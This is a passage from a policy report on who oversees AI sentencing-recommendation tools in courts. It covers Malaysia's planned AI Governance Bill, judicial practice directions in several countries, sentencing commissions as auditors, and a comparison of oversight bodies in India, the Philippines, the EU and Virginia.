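Much of the other recent guidance concerns text produced by language models. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* describes a Caribbean Court of Justice practice direction that requires people who use generative AI to explain, if the court asks, how they checked its output. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that the South African judiciary's draft policy was still unfinished in October 2026, and describes a South African application that cited nine cases, only two of which existed. In England and Wales, the judiciary last updated its AI guidance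 for judges in October 2025, and its newer position statement adds five general principles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

Rules meant to catch invented cases would not reveal that a sentencing program had been adding time for unemployment.

### Where Malaysia stands

Malaysia's government is preparing an AI Governance Bill. The Blavatnik School of Government reported that the country's National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026, and that the digital ministry then expected to introduce the bill by the end of the year. By October the expected introduction had moved to early 2027, according to El Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب*, which cites the state news agency Bernama. On 24 November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described to Parliament what the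 bill would do.

The bill would regulate developers and deployers of AI, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). If it covers the courts, Sarawak Information Systems could count as a developer and the court administration as a deployer. The minister has said the bill would apply to all sectors, with duties that depend on how much harm a system could do. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would face stricter safeguards. A program that recommends prison terms should count as high-risk, but no public statement about the bill appears to mention sentencing.

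The bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Incident reports would help if a clerk noticed that the program had used another man's conviction, but would be much less useful against a small bias that nobody in the courtroom could see. The government is also developing an AI Safety Institute to research and test AI risks. The institute might have the expertise to audit the program, but it would belong to the executive, so the judiciary would have good reason to resist giving it power over a sentencing tool without guarantees of independence.

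Data protection law offers little help in supervising court software in Malaysia. The EU relies on data protection authorities for this, but Malaysia's *Personal Data Protection Act 2010* covers commercial transactions and has exemptions for prosecutions and court orders.

The judiciary is writing its own rules. In October 2026 the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, promised a practice direction on AI within weeks, according to Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026). It would apply to lawyers and court officers. He said it was needed because AI can write persuasive submissions that are completely wrong. It appears not to have been published as of late November. Nothing he said suggests that it will cover the sentencing program.

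He also said that judges already have their own guidance on using AI. That guidance does not appear to be public either, so it is unknown whether it covers how to treat a recommended sentence. In July the Blavatnik School of Government had found only general ethical codes for judges, none written for AI. The guidance may be more recent, or the courts may have kept it internal. It is also unclear which document covers magistrates, who use the program most. They pass sentence, but Malaysia's ethical codes class them as judicial officers, separate from superior court judges.

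### Sentencing commissions as overseers

A country that already has a sentencing commission or council could extend that body's work to software. These bodies already have sentencing data and people who know how to analyse it, which a new body would take years to build up. US federal courts must send the U.S. Sentencing Commission the records of each sentence, including the judge's reasons, within 30 days. Virginia's worksheets already give its commission most of the records an auditor would need.

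Virginia has enough drug cases to find small faults quickly. At the rate seen in the year to June 2025, its courts would take about ten weeks to supply the 1,400 cases needed in the earlier example, where a one-month gap affected a tenth of defendants.

Rape sentencing is much harder to monitor. Virginia's main rape figures covered 191 cases that year, and sentences for rape differ by years rather than months. With a standard deviation of four years, finding a one-year gap between two equal groups would take about 500 cases, or more than two and a half years of data. An auditor of a sentencing program for rape cases would have to rely more on test runs with invented defendants and on close reading of individual cases.

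The Sentencing Council for England and Wales has a suitable mix of members for overseeing AI in sentencing. Eight of its 14 members come from the judiciary, and the law lists the experience that the other six may bring, including criminal defence, victims' welfare and statistics. The Council already has a duty to monitor the effects of its guidelines, but it has no power to inspect or suspend software. Parliament would have to pass a law giving it those powers before it could take on this role.

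Commissions are also exposed to politics. In 2025 the UK Parliament passed a law to override a Council guideline that would have encouraged courts to request pre-sentence reports on offenders from ethnic minorities. Parliament was entitled to do so, but a commission that found ethnic bias in a popular sentencing program could expect similar pressure. Delays in appointing members can do as much damage. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had too few members to change its guidelines from early 2019 until August 2022, because the President and Senate had not filled vacancies. If an oversight body lost its quorum for that long, courts could keep using a faulty program for three years. A rule that approval expires unless the body renews it would prevent this.

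A commission that writes guidelines also has a conflict of interest if it audits software meant to apply them. If a program produced harsh results because the guideline was harsh, the commission would have to criticise its own work. The auditors would have to be separate from the people who wrote the guidelines, as with tools that a commission designs itself. Malaysia does not appear to have a sentencing commission, so it would have to create a body or extend the powers of an existing one.

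### How the bodies compare

The table compares four bodies that have, or would have, some authority over sentencing tools. Pakistan's guidelines and Malaysia's present rules create no comparable body.

| | India: Apex Body and AI Committees | Philippines: Supreme Court | EU: national authority | Virginia: sentencing commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | In force | Court software from December 2027 | In force |
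| Who appoints it | Mainly chief justices | The President appoints the justices | Varies by country | Chief Justice, legislature and governor |
| Approval before use | Yes | Yes | No, the developer checks itself | Designs its own tools |
| Audit access | Code and data, but in-house only | Audits required | Data, documents and, if necessary, code | Worksheets and sentences |
| Power to suspend | Yes | Presumably, by withdrawing authorisation | Yes | Can revise its tools, subject to the legislature |
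| Publication | Annual reports; courts may withhold parts of the register | Judges must disclose AI use | Public database of high-risk systems | Annual report and case data |
| Complaints | To the court about banned uses; wider grievances to the Apex Body | No separate route reported | Open to anyone | No separate route reported |

India's draft gives its bodies the widest powers but has courts audit themselves. The EU's authorities will be more independent of the courts but will have no power over AI systems before launch. A country could combine the two by requiring approval before launch, as India's draft does, and having an authority outside the judiciary do the audits.

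### Has any body stopped a sentencing tool?

No published account of Malaysia's program mentions an outside body suspending it or ordering changes to it. No such case appears to be known for any other sentence recommendation system. The courts in Wisconsin and Kansas ruled on individual sentences and left the tools in use.

The closest case is OXREC, but it was a risk assessment tool, and the Dutch probation services paused it themselves. Virginia's commission improved its tool for drug and property offenders by splitting it in two, but the commission had also designed the tool.

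The lack of suspensions is a poor guide to how many sentencing programs are faulty. The errors in OXREC became known only when an inspectorate examined its code, and no outside body is known to have examined the code of Malaysia's program.
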